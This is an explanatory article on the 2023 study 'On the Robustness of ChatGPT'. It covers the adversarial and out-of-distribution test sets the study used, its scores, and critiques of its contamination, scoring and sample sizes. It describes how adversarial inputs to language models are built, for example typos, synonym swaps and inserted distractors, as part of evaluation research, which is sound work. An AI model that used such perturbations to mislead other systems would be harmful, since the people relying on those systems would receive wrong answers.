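# On the Robustness of ChatGPT: the 2023 adversarial and out-of-distribution evaluation

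## What the study tried to measure, and the test sets it used

In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Jindong Wang, Xixu Hu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, ran one of the first tests of how well OpenAI's chatbot handled sentences altered to cause mistakes and kinds of text that may not have been in its training data. They released the study in February 2023 and presented it at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. ChatGPT did better than most of the models they compared it with, but it still got many items wrong.

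ChatGPT was then less than three months old. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) had admitted that the model was sensitive to small changes of wording. It might claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight rephrasing. OpenAI gave no measurement of this sensitivity, and outsiders could not easily make one because ChatGPT had no public programming interface, which would have let their software send it questions in bulk. Testers mostly had to use the chat window until OpenAI opened an interface on 1 March 2023, a date reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its ChatGPT and Whisper models available via cloud APIs* (2023).

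OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's training data, so Jindong Wang and colleagues could not compare it with the test data to see what was unfamiliar to the model, as researchers normally would. They turned to public test sets: AdvGLUE and ANLI for altered or deliberately difficult text, and Flipkart and DDXPlus for unfamiliar data.

### Two kinds of robustness

Robustness here means how well a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs are altered or unfamiliar. The study treats these two cases separately.

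An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model errs while a person would still answer correctly. The usual formula for robustness to such inputs is

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\; \max_{|\delta|\le \epsilon}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here x is an input, y its correct answer and f the model. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. δ is a change to the input, and ε limits its size. The max is the highest loss that any permitted change can cause for a given input, and 𝔼 averages these losses over the data. A robust model keeps this average low. The formula fits text only loosely, because a word can't be changed by one per cent the way a pixel's brightness can. In practice δ is a typo, a synonym or an added phrase, and it counts as "small" if a human reader would still give the same answer.

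Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are data of a different kind, source or period from what the model was trained on. Nobody has tampered with them. The corresponding formula is

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}^{e}}\; \ell\big(f(x),\,y\big)$$

where each e is one source of data, such as film reviews or patient interviews, and 𝒬 is the whole range of sources a model might face. The worst case has gone, and what remains is an average over sources. A model could do well by this second standard and badly by the first, since a rare but reliable way of causing errors hardly moves an average.

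No one could compute either quantity for ChatGPT. The study evaluated an existing model rather than training one, so the minimum over models drops out. The maximum covers every permitted change, but the researchers used a static test, a fixed set of difficult sentences that weren't written with ChatGPT in mind. Such a test can easily miss changes that work on ChatGPT in particular, which an adaptive attack would have searched for, so it tends to overestimate a model's robustness. For the OOD evaluation, the study used two datasets to represent everything in 𝒬.

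### How the scoring works

For altered text the study reports the attack success rate (ASR), which it took from the paper that introduced AdvGLUE, *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) by Boxin Wang, Chejian Xu and colleagues. (The lead authors of the two studies share only a surname.) Strictly, ASR is the share of items a model gets right in their original form and wrong once altered:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{number of items right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{number of items right before the change}}$$

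Both papers print the formula as a sum of fractions, which would mean dividing by zero whenever the model got the original example wrong. The formula is sensibly read as a ratio of two counts.

Suppose a model labels ten film reviews as positive or negative and gets eight right. Someone then adds typos to all ten, and two of those eight answers become wrong. The attack success rate (ASR), where lower is better, is 2/8, or 25%. The two reviews that the model misjudged at the start do not count towards the ASR. If they stay wrong, the plain error rate on the altered reviews is 40%. Calculating the ASR therefore requires the model's answers to both the original and the altered reviews.

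The score for the unfamiliar data is F1, where higher is better. It combines precision (the share of reviews labelled negative that are negative) with recall (the share of negative reviews that the model identifies) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A model with precision of 0.8 and recall of 0.5 gets about 0.62, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.65, because the formula gives more weight to the lower value.

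### AdvGLUE

GLUE is a set of language tasks that researchers used heavily to rank models from around 2018 to 2020. AdvGLUE is an adversarial version of five of those tasks. In SST-2, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The other three, MNLI, RTE and QNLI, are forms of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI uses all three answers, RTE merges the last two, and in QNLI the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a given question.

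Boxin Wang and colleagues started from GLUE's development sets, which researchers use to check models before the final test. They took 1,000 items from each of the larger tasks and all the items from the two smaller ones. Then they applied 14 attack methods, some of which add existing difficult cases instead of altering GLUE items.

| Kind of attack | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | TextBugger | "huge" becomes "hu ge" |
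| Word substitution | TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO | "chest" becomes "torso" |
| Mixtures of these | CompAttack | "bubble" becomes "bybble" |
| Rewritten syntax | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | a sentence recast to open with "There exists" |
| Distraction | StressTest, CheckList | a random web link, or "and true is true", after the sentence |
| Human-written cases | CheckList, StressTest, ANLI, AdvSQuAD | praise for a film that the reviewer once found annoying |

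Word-level attacks build adversarial examples against one model, called the surrogate, before the examples are tried on others. TextFooler, for instance, ranks the words of a sentence by how much they matter to the surrogate's prediction, then swaps the important ones for near-synonyms. AdvGLUE used three surrogates from the generation of language models before ChatGPT: BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models working together. The AdvGLUE team kept an example only if it misled all three, hoping to catch weaknesses that many models share. They also removed word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed, and kept the sentence-level examples that an automatic measure rated closest in meaning to the original.

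Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example. To qualify, workers first had to label at least 85% of a training batch correctly. At least four of the five had to agree on a label, and that label had to match the original.

Filtering removed about 90% of the generated examples. The paper's abstract attributes this to attacks that changed the meaning or misled the annotators too, but the detailed breakdown shows that most of the loss came from automatic filtering. That stage removed 60–80% of the examples because they failed to transfer to other models or changed too many words. Of those that remained, 30–40% were removed because annotators disagreed and another 20–30% because the label had changed. Without this human check, the benchmark would have been close to useless, since many of the "errors" would have been reasonable answers to garbled sentences.

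One example the annotators kept comes from a film review. The original sentence says the film's primitive force "seems to bubble up from the vast collective memory of the combatants". CompAttack changed "bubble" to "bybble", and the prediction went from positive to negative. Another example shows how lenient the annotators could be. In a pair of Quora questions about strangers who have influenced your life, SememePSO changed "influenced" to "infected", but the pair is still labeled equivalent.

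Annotators did not check the distractions or the human-written cases, because the team considered them valid by construction or trusted the checks of the people who first collected them. The team sampled enough of these cases to give each attack similar weight.

The benchmark was hard for the models of its day. DeBERTa, the best model the team tested, averaged 92.67 on GLUE and 60.86 on AdvGLUE, while ELECTRA fell from 93.16 to 41.69. ELECTRA did worse on AdvGLUE than RoBERTa (50.21) even though it was not a surrogate, which is decent evidence that the examples carry over from one model to another. They may carry over less well to a model as different as ChatGPT.

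Boxin Wang's team kept 4,978 AdvGLUE items, about nine tenths of the benchmark, as a hidden test set. Researchers had to upload a model to have it scored on that set, and nobody outside OpenAI could upload ChatGPT, so Jindong Wang and colleagues used the public tenth. They also drew 30 AdvGLUE sentences at random and translated them into Chinese by hand for a side test of machine translation.

### ANLI

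People wrote the items in ANLI to expose a model's weaknesses, whereas most of AdvGLUE comes from algorithms. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues gave crowd workers a short passage and a target answer ("definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither) and asked them to write a statement that fitted the target but that the model would misjudge. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. When the model erred, two other people checked the label, and a third broke any tie.

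The team did this three times, with a stronger model each time. Round one used a BERT model and passages from Wikipedia. For round two, the team trained a group of RoBERTa models on more data, including what the workers had written in round one. Round three added the round-two material to the training data and widened the passages to include news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles. As the models improved, the workers needed more attempts per passage, averaging 3.4 in round one and 6.4 in rounds two and three. The share of their statements that produced a confirmed error fell from about 18% to between 8% and 9%.

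One round-three passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch during a game and left with the crowd chanting its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, since people do not chant a name they think is wrong, but the model classified the statement as undetermined by the passage.

ANLI's three test sets, with 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 items, contain only items that the models they were written against were confirmed to get wrong. The BERT model from round one therefore scores zero on the first set, and the groups of RoBERTa models score around 20% on the sets written against them, where guessing would give 33%. Close relatives of these models may score low partly because of how the items were chosen, but ChatGPT was not used to choose them. ANLI also overlaps a little with AdvGLUE, the other adversarial test set, because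 Boxin Wang's team had included some ANLI items in it.

### Flipkart and DDXPlus

Researchers usually test OOD robustness by training a model on data from one source and testing it on data from others. Several of the ChatGPT study's researchers had just built a benchmark this way. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained 21 models on GLUE tasks and tested them on 15 other datasets, where the models lost a fifth of their score on average. But GLUE-X relies on well-known datasets such as IMDB film reviews and Yelp ratings, which had been online for years, so they might already be familiar to a model trained on a large part of the web.

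Jindong Wang and colleagues chose out-of-distribution datasets by release date. OpenAI described GPT-3.5, the series behind ChatGPT, as trained on text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021 (AIwire, 2022), so a dataset released in 2022 or later had a fair chance of being new to ChatGPT. Release date is an imperfect guide, however, because a new dataset can contain older text.

The Flipkart dataset contains product reviews from an Indian online shop, each labelled positive, neutral or negative. It had also been a test set in GLUE-X. According to Kaggle's *Flipkart Product Reviews With Sentiment Dataset*, it has 205,053 rows covering 104 types of product. To make the experiment easier, the researchers kept only the 331 reviews that were between 150 and 160 characters long. The reviews are hastily written and mostly unpunctuated. In one labelled positive, the buyer calls a book's cover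 "not upto mark" but its content "really good".

*DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) contains about 1.3 million synthetic patients, generated from a medical knowledge base that draws on more than 20,000 papers. For each patient, a program picks an age, a sex and a recent travel history, then a disease based on how common it is for such a person, then symptoms and medical history based on the disease. All 49 diseases belong to a group associated with cough, sore throat or breathing trouble. The team raised the rates of the rarest ones to at least 10% so that they would appear in the data, which makes the mix of patients very different from that in a real waiting room.

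For the ChatGPT study, researchers randomly sampled 100 records from the test portion. *CLIMB* (2026), a later benchmark built on the same data, reports that this portion holds 134,529 records. The researchers translated the sampled records from French using the dataset's own dictionaries and formatted each as a conversation, which gave the patient's age, sex and first complaint, then a doctor's questions and the answers. The model had to choose one of the 49 diagnoses or reply "cannot decide".

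Fansi Tchango and colleagues built the dataset because doctors at this stage rarely settle on one disease. Each record includes a ranked list of plausible diagnoses produced by a commercial diagnostic system, and the team excluded any patient whose true disease was missing from that list. The right answer is therefore always plausible, but it may not be the most likely one given the evidence, so even a very good doctor would get some cases wrong.

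## The February 2023 experiment and its results

Jindong Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT and nine other models 2,207 items to classify and had ChatGPT and four others translate 30 sentences. The organisers of ICLR's 2023 workshop *Trustworthy and Reliable Large-Scale Machine Learning Models* (RTML) listed the study as one of two oral papers.

### How the researchers ran it

Some of the team were in mainland China, where ChatGPT was unavailable, so Hao Chen, a co-author living in the United States, ran every test on ChatGPT and OpenAI's other models. Chen tested ChatGPT by submitting questions through the website and collecting the answers, as Jindong Wang (2023) explained in the tutorial *On the Robustness of ChatGPT (and NLP Foundation Models)*.

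All the ChatGPT answers came from the version of 13 February 2023. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company changed the free plan's model that day so that it could serve more users. It also made a faster version, formerly called Turbo, the default for paying subscribers and kept the previous one available for a while. The researchers give only the date, so it's unclear which of these models Chen used.

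The tests were zero-shot, meaning that each model got an instruction and an item, with no worked examples and no further training for the task. The prompt for film reviews began "Please classify the following sentence into either positive or negative" and ended with a request for only one of those two words. For natural language inference, the researchers used the field's jargon and asked whether two sentences were "entailment or not_entailment". A model could interpret both sentences correctly and still fail because it couldn't interpret the question.

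For some tasks, the prompts in Wang's tutorial slides differ from those in the paper. For pairs of Quora questions, for example, the answer options are "yes" and "no" in the slides but "equivalent" and "not_equivalent" in the paper. The researchers published one score per model and task, so the effect of the wording is unknown. They acknowledged that better prompts could improve ChatGPT's performance.

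Models that write free text don't always stick to the permitted answers, so the researchers processed some outputs by hand. Microsoft warns on the project's web page that running the code will not by itself reproduce the final results, because someone has to clean up the answers first. The researchers gave no rule for this cleaning, and the right label is much less obvious for a paragraph that weighs both sides than for "positive" with a full stop after it.

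### The comparison models

The two smallest models were DeBERTa-L and BART-L, with 435 million and 407 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers used versions that other developers had already trained on natural language inference. Such a model can sort reviews without being trained on them. The usual method is to have it judge whether the text supports a statement such as "this review is positive", then repeat this for each other label. The researchers noted that the model has an advantage over models that write free text because it can only choose from the list of labels.

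The other seven models generate text. Five had weights that anyone could download: GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Flan-T5 (11 billion), GPT-NeoX (20 billion), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). The other two, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were OpenAI models from the same family as ChatGPT. The researchers listed both at 175 billion parameters and gave the same figure for ChatGPT, although they wrote that OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's technical details.

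OpenAI shut down both text-davinci models on 4 January 2024, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired systems, so nobody outside the company can now repeat the comparison in full.

### The scores

The first six rows below show the attack success rates the researchers reported (lower is better), and the last two show F1 scores (higher is better). "Best other model" excludes ChatGPT and text-davinci-003.

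| Test set | Items | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 | Best other model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 40.5 (Flan-T5) | 50.0 |
| QQP | 78 | 18.0 | 55.1 | 28.2 (text-davinci-002) | 50.0 |
| MNLI | 121 | 32.2 | 44.6 | 48.8 (Flan-T5) | 66.7 |
| QNLI | 148 | 34.5 | 38.5 | 45.3 (text-davinci-002) | 50.0 |
| RTE | 81 | 24.7 | 34.6 | 35.8 (text-davinci-002) | 50.0 |
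| ANLI, round 3 | 1,200 | 55.3 | 62.9 | 57.7 (BART-L) | 66.7 |
| Flipkart (F1) | 331 | 60.6 | 57.3 | 60.6 (DeBERTa-L) | 20.0 |
| DDXPlus (F1) | 100 | 20.2 | 19.6 | 18.9 (text-davinci-002) | 4.0 |

The first five rows are from AdvGLUE. Each of ChatGPT's scores in those rows equals a whole number of wrong answers divided by the total number of items (59 of 148 on SST-2, 14 of 78 on QQP), so the scores appear to be plain error rates.

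ChatGPT has the lowest error on all six adversarial tasks in the paper's table. Its lead is large on MNLI, where it made 39 errors and text-davinci-003 made 54. On SST-2, it misclassified one fewer sentence than Flan-T5, and it ranks first only because the researchers left out a model called T0. Microsoft's project page lists T0 with a better SST-2 score of 36.5. The researchers still marked ChatGPT's SST-2 score as second best in the table and credited the model with winning five of the six tasks.

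Under these conditions, six of the nine other models did no better than guessing on QNLI, and six did no better on RTE. GPT-J and BLOOM had identical scores on seven of the eight test sets despite their very different sizes, as would happen if both gave the same answer to every item. Beating such models is weak evidence of robustness, so the comparison with OpenAI's two older models is more informative. ChatGPT did better than both on every adversarial set, though by uneven margins. Strangely, text-davinci-003 did worse than chance on QQP, with an error rate of 55.1% against its predecessor's 28.2%.

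ANLI was the hardest of the adversarial sets for ChatGPT. The researchers used only ANLI's third round, and ChatGPT got more than half of the items wrong. Random guessing would get two thirds wrong.

ChatGPT's advantage mostly disappeared on the unfamiliar data. On Flipkart it tied with DeBERTa-L, a model about 400 times smaller by the researchers' figures, and four other models scored between 57 and 59. On DDXPlus the three OpenAI models scored highest, with F1 scores of 19 to 20. GPT-NeoX came next with 12.3, while OPT and BLOOM scored below 1. But ChatGPT led text-davinci-003 by only 0.6 points on 100 patients.

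### Examples of errors

The researchers printed a few of the altered items with the models' answers. In one, from QNLI, the question is what kind of water body is rumoured to hide Genghis Khan's burial site. The accompanying sentence contains the answer, a river that was diverted over the grave according to folklore. The attack added a meaningless user name, "@uN66rN", in front of the question, and both ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 responded that the sentence did not contain the answer.

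In another pair, from Quora, one question asks for a translation into English and the other, full of typos, asks for one "from Bengali to English lagnuage". Only the second names a source language, so the correct label is "not equivalent". ChatGPT labeled the pair equivalent, while text-davinci-003 labeled it correctly.

The researchers did not print the models' answers to the clean versions, so the user name and the typos may not have caused the errors. ChatGPT might have missed the Bengali question even with perfect spelling. It did resist some attacks that worked on text-davinci-003. When an attacker added a random web link to the one-line review "holden caulfield did it better", text-davinci-003 called the review positive, while ChatGPT correctly called it negative.

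The Flipkart errors are harder to interpret, and at least one comes from a wrong label. A buyer calls an item the "worst product" and reports that it gave off smoke and burned. The dataset labels this review "positive", so ChatGPT's answer, "negative", counted as a mistake.

### Medical suggestions instead of a diagnosis

For DDXPlus, the researchers told the model to imagine being an intern doctor and to answer in a single word, but 29 of the 50 permitted answers, including "cannot decide", are longer than one word.

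Jindong Wang and colleagues reported that ChatGPT tended not to give a definitive diagnosis. It offered suggestions and analysis, then recommended tests and an in-person consultation. When the information was insufficient, it acknowledged this and explained why. The researchers approved of this caution and thought it promising for computer-aided diagnosis.

A hedged reply is probably better for a real patient than a one-word verdict, but the F1 score needs one label per patient. Suppose the true disease is influenza and ChatGPT replies that influenza and bronchitis are both plausible and that the patient should see a doctor. A scorer could mark this correct because it names influenza first, or file it under "cannot decide" and mark it wrong. The researchers did not explain which they did, or how many of the 100 replies were hedged like this, so no one can tell how much the F1 score of 20.2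 reflects poor diagnosis rather than caution. Every patient in the dataset has a disease from the list, so "cannot decide" is never correct, and a model would occasionally get credit by guessing instead.

The dataset would have allowed partial credit, because Fansi Tchango and colleagues attached a probability to each disease on a patient's list of plausible diagnoses. In *H-DDx*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 22 later models on 730 DDXPlus patients and showed that the scoring method affects the rankings. All-or-nothing scoring counts a viral cold and a migraine as equally bad guesses for influenza. When they gave credit for closely related diseases, one small medical model rose from 20th place to 2nd. ChatGPT's narrow lead over related models might also disappear under a different scoring method.

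### The translation test

The researchers translated the 30 altered sentences into Chinese themselves and used three automatic measures to compare the models' translations with theirs. BLEU, the best known, counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. GLEU is similar, and METEOR also gives credit for looser matches between words. Higher scores are better on all three.

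| Model | BLEU | GLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 30.60 | 40.01 | 61.88 |
| ChatGPT | 26.27 | 37.29 | 58.95 |
| text-davinci-002 | 24.97 | 36.30 | 59.28 |
| OPUS-MT | 18.11 | 26.78 | 46.38 |
| Trans-OPUS-MT | 15.23 | 24.89 | 45.02 |

In the translation test, ChatGPT scored below text-davinci-003 on every measure and slightly below text-davinci-002 on METEOR. The two OPUS models, then the most downloaded English-to-Chinese translators on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, scored much lower. The researchers found the translations by all three OpenAI models readable and reasonable despite the alterations, and suggested that this resilience might come from GPT-3, the model on which OpenAI built the two text-davinci models.

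The test compares the models as translators but hardly measures robustness, because a model that translates well in general would rank first in this table even if typos hurt it badly. Measuring robustness would require translations of the same 30 sentences without the typos and distractions, to show how much the alterations reduce translation quality.

### What the researchers made of the results

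"On the Robustness of ChatGPT" mainly concludes that ChatGPT did better than most of the other models but still made many mistakes, which is what the experiment measured. The paper's explanations for these results go beyond what was measured, and it presents several of them as possibilities.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, may make models more robust. The researchers pointed to Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model that matched or beat several larger ones. This comparison is suggestive at best, since the models also differ in design, training data and size. A proper test would compare one model before and after instruction tuning. The other evidence is mixed. T0, which is also instruction-tuned, did worse than guessing on both MNLI and ANLI, and Flan-T5 did worse than guessing on ANLI.

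The researchers offered two explanations for the DDXPlus results: ChatGPT and the text-davinci models have very many parameters, and ChatGPT, as a chatbot, may be better at following the conversation between doctor and patient. They tested neither explanation, and their results count against both. BLOOM is just as large but scored 0.1, while text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did not build as a chatbot, came within a point of ChatGPT. Giving the models the same patients as plain lists of symptoms would have shown whether the dialogue format made any difference.

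*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* also conjectures that ChatGPT struggled with altered text because its training data had been cleaned of such text. It proposes adding adversarial examples to the training data or correcting the spelling of inputs, but tests neither.

In the paper, the researchers left open whether large models solve the problem of unfamiliar data. They conceded that product reviews and medical diagnosis are common subjects online, so the two datasets may not have been unfamiliar to ChatGPT. In the tutorial slides, Wang concluded more firmly that "OOD is NOT solved by LLMs" and that models still need further training for particular fields. The low scores show that ChatGPT was unreliable on these two tasks, but not that unfamiliarity was the reason, because the researchers had no matching scores on familiar data. They listed a comparison with data from before 2021 as future work.

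An appendix tries to explain from learning theory why large models do as well as they do. It starts from a standard result: with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\big|\text{true error}-\text{training error}\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where m is the number of training examples and |ℋ| is the number of different models that training could have produced. More data makes the right-hand side smaller, so a model's performance in training becomes a better guide to its performance afterwards. The researchers wrote that increasing both m and |ℋ| could lower the error, but a larger |ℋ| makes this bound looser. The result also assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data, which is exactly what an out-of-distribution test gives up.

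A second theorem in the appendix covers new data that comes from a different source. It bounds the error on the new data by a sum that includes the error on the original data and a measure of how much the two sources differ. The researchers suggested that large models succeed by making the error on the original data very small, but cautioned that this argument was not rigorous. They couldn't calculate the difference between the sources for ChatGPT because that requires its training data.

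## Checks on the test data and the scoring

OpenAI has not disclosed ChatGPT's training data, so it is possible that the model had seen some of the test items before.

### Contamination before the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or the items they were adapted from. A contaminated model can answer partly from memory, which makes it look better than it is. Jindong Wang and colleagues rejected GLUE and GLUE-X as out-of-distribution tests because OpenAI might have trained ChatGPT on all of GLUE. However, they used AdvGLUE without raising the same objection, although most of it consists of altered GLUE items.

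AdvGLUE's altered sentences keep their original labels, so a model that had memorised an original and recognised it despite the typos could answer correctly from memory. The AdvGLUE paper came out in November 2021, just after the cut-off that OpenAI gave for GPT-3.5's training text, so the altered sentences may not have been in the main training run even if the originals were. ANLI, the other adversarial set, had been online since 2019. Filtering out exact copies of test items would not rule out contamination, because paraphrased and translated items can pass such filters and still raise scores, according to earlier research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026).

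Some direct evidence about OpenAI's models comes from *Task Contamination*, in which Li and Flanigan (2023) asked 12 language models to produce training examples for 16 classification tasks. Both text-davinci models and the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released to developers in March 2023 could do so for SST-2, RTE and QNLI, three of AdvGLUE's five tasks. GPT-J, OPT and BLOOM could not, but this proves little, because models without instruction tuning can't follow such a request. The examples did not have to match real ones, so they suggest that a model was trained on the task but don't show that it was trained on any particular test item.

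Li and Flanigan also looked at datasets released after a model's training data was collected. In 51 pairings of a model with such a dataset, the model could not produce examples of the task, and only one model did significantly better than always giving the most common label. Models trained specifically for each task did about as well on new datasets as on old ones, which suggests that the new datasets were not harder.

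Contamination would lower ChatGPT's error rates, so it doesn't undermine the finding that ChatGPT got many items wrong. It does make ChatGPT's lead over other models less certain. If OpenAI's training data contained more of GLUE than the training data for GPT-J or BLOOM did, part of the lead over those two models comes from familiarity with the test. The comparison with the text-davinci models is fairer, because they probably had similar exposure.

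Jindong Wang and colleagues stated that neither Flipkart nor DDXPlus had appeared in ChatGPT's training data, but they could infer this only from the datasets' 2022 release dates. They argued that even if ChatGPT had learned from similar material, data from a later period would still differ from it. This is plausible for Flipkart's product reviews, since products and slang change. It is much less plausible for DDXPlus, whose synthetic patients come from a knowledge base of existing medical literature, because the symptoms of a disease such as influenza don't depend on when a dataset is published. The researchers accepted that both subjects are common online and called for new datasets from rarer fields. Any overlap with the training data would again have inflated ChatGPT's scores.

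### Leakage through the test

Testing a model can also put the test items into the training data of later models. Hao Chen submitted the test items through the ChatGPT website, and OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what people typed there. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 255 papers on OpenAI's models, including the robustness study. They judged 212 relevant and found that 90 of these had used the website, exposing about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets to OpenAI.

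They list the public AdvGLUE items for all five tasks and the test set of ANLI's third round as more than 95% exposed. Flipkart and DDXPlus are in the lowest category, under 5%, and the robustness study used well under 1% of each.

Exposure does not prove that OpenAI trained on the items. Users could opt out, although Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of the research teams had done so. The robustness study's prompts also contained no correct answers, but Balloccu and colleagues argue that test items are still useful for training when they come with task instructions. The website may have added little risk for AdvGLUE, because anyone could already download the public items with their labels.

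None of this affects the February 2023 scores, because ChatGPT answered the questions before OpenAI could train on them. For models that OpenAI trained later, a low error rate on AdvGLUE or ANLI could partly reflect earlier exposure to the questions. Most of Flipkart and DDXPlus remained unused and could supply fresh samples.

The model was also changing while people tested it. In *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023) repeated an earlier team's test, in which ChatGPT judged whether tweets were for or against a person or cause. On 860 tweets about three topics, the 30 January version's average F1 score was about 12 points higher than the earlier team had reported. The paid version of 13 February scored about 6 points lower than the January one. This drop is larger than ChatGPT's lead over text-davinci-003 on SST-2 or QNLI in the robustness study, which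 also used a version released on 13 February.

The earlier team's test might have leaked the tweets to OpenAI, which would explain why both later versions beat the first result. But the February version gained less than one point on a second set of tweets that the same team had also used. The model may instead have improved. Aiyappa and colleagues also changed their method, putting many tweets into one conversation in January and starting a new conversation for each tweet in February. They concluded that they could neither prove leakage nor rule it out.

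The robustness study handled some of these problems better than many papers of its time. Jindong Wang's team stated which version of ChatGPT they tested, which only 62 of the 212 papers reviewed by Balloccu and colleagues did. The team also tested every model on the same items, whereas Balloccu and colleagues found 88 papers that had compared models on different amounts of data.

### Error rates and attack success rates

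The study's attack success rates appear to be plain error rates. Nobody can calculate the strict rates without the models' answers to the unaltered items.

Suppose two models each get 20 of RTE's 81 altered items wrong, as ChatGPT did. The first answered all 81 originals correctly, so its strict attack success rate is 24.7%. The second also got the original versions of those 20 items wrong, so its strict rate is zero. The alterations harmed only the first model, but both would have the same score in the study's table. The strict rate can't be calculated for ANLI, because people wrote its statements from scratch and there are no unaltered originals. ChatGPT's score of 55.3% on ANLI could therefore reflect fragility or a general weakness at natural language inference.

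The identical scores of GPT-J and BLOOM show how much the choice of measure matters. Boxin Wang and colleagues published the number of public items with each label, so readers can calculate the score of a model that always gives the same answer.

| Task | Constant answer | Resulting error rate | Reported for GPT-J and BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | positive | 72/148 = 48.6% | 48.7% |
| QQP | equivalent | 46/78 = 59.0% | 59.0% |
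| QNLI | either | 74/148 = 50.0% | 50.0% |
| RTE | entailment | 46/81 = 56.8% | 56.8% |

Apart from a rounding difference on SST-2, the match is too close to be a coincidence. Flan-T5's scores fit the same pattern on QQP, QNLI and RTE. The published label counts for MNLI cover 283 items, not the 121 in the study, so they can't be used to check that task. A model that calls every review positive will never change its answer because of a typo, so its strict attack success rate would be zero. By that measure a useless model is perfectly robust, so a robustness test also needs to report accuracy on the original items.

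Jindong Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they had no measure of how good ChatGPT's performance was. One possible measure is human accuracy, which Boxin Wang's team reported for altered items. The team also tested its crowd workers on ordinary GLUE items.

| Task | ChatGPT, altered items | People, altered items | People, ordinary items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 60.1% | 87% | 89.2% |
| QQP | 82.1% | 89% | 86.4% |
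| MNLI | 67.8% | 89% | 80.4% |
| QNLI | 65.5% | 85% | 85.6% |
| RTE | 75.3% | 92% | 85.8% |

ChatGPT trailed people by about 7 points on QQP and 27 on SST-2, but the human figures for altered items are inflated. Boxin Wang and colleagues picked one of each item's five annotators at random and compared that person's label with the majority label. They had already discarded every item on which fewer than four of the five agreed, so the expected accuracy could not be lower than 80%. This probably explains why people appear to do better on altered MNLI items than on ordinary ones.

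The human figures also leave out the distractions and the human-written cases, which annotators did not check. These make up about 35% of AdvGLUE's hidden test set and include the cases on which the older models did worst. ChatGPT was very likely behind careful human readers on SST-2, where the gap is widest, but the exact size of the gap means little.

Flipkart had no comparable human check. The researchers printed five of its reviews and marked ChatGPT wrong on four. Besides the review of the burning product, which is labeled positive, the five include a positive-labeled review saying a car cover "will not fit" and a negative-labeled one that twice calls the item "working fine". Five chosen examples can't show how common such labels are, but they give reason to doubt that ChatGPT's F1 score of 60.6 reflects only its own mistakes.

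The researchers also warned against reading too much into tests of this kind. They had tested the models only without further training, though such training might have changed the results, and had barely examined longer written answers. They also pointed out that ChatGPT was a chatbot, and that classification tests did not measure how robust it was in ordinary conversation.

### Sampling error

Jindong Wang and colleagues admitted that their test sets were small and blamed the lack of a programming interface. They gave no error bars, but the published scores are enough to calculate them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, showed that the usual method, which assumes that a score varies along a bell curve, makes error bars too narrow when a test is small. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5%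 of the time. One alternative they recommend is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the share of wrong answers, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The intervals below are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the study.

| Test set | Items | ChatGPT's error rate | text-davinci-003's error rate |
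|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 81 | 24.7% (16.6–35.1) | 34.6% (25.1–45.4) |
| QQP | 78 | 18.0% (11.0–27.9) | 55.1% (44.1–65.7) |
| All AdvGLUE tasks | 576 | 31.8% (28.1–35.7) | 43.1% (39.1–47.1) |
| ANLI, round 3 | 1,200 | 55.3% (52.5–58.1) | 62.9% (60.1–65.6) |

On RTE, ChatGPT made 20 errors and text-davinci-003 made 28, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. Over all 576 AdvGLUE items, ChatGPT made 183 errors and text-davinci-003 made 248, and the intervals are well apart. Nearly half of that difference comes from QQP, where text-davinci-003 did worse than chance. Without QQP, ChatGPT still leads, but the gap shrinks from 11.3 percentage points to 7.2, and its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 13. On ANLI, ChatGPT clearly beats text-davinci-003, but its lead over the much smaller BART-L, which had an error rate of 57.7%, could easily be due to chance.

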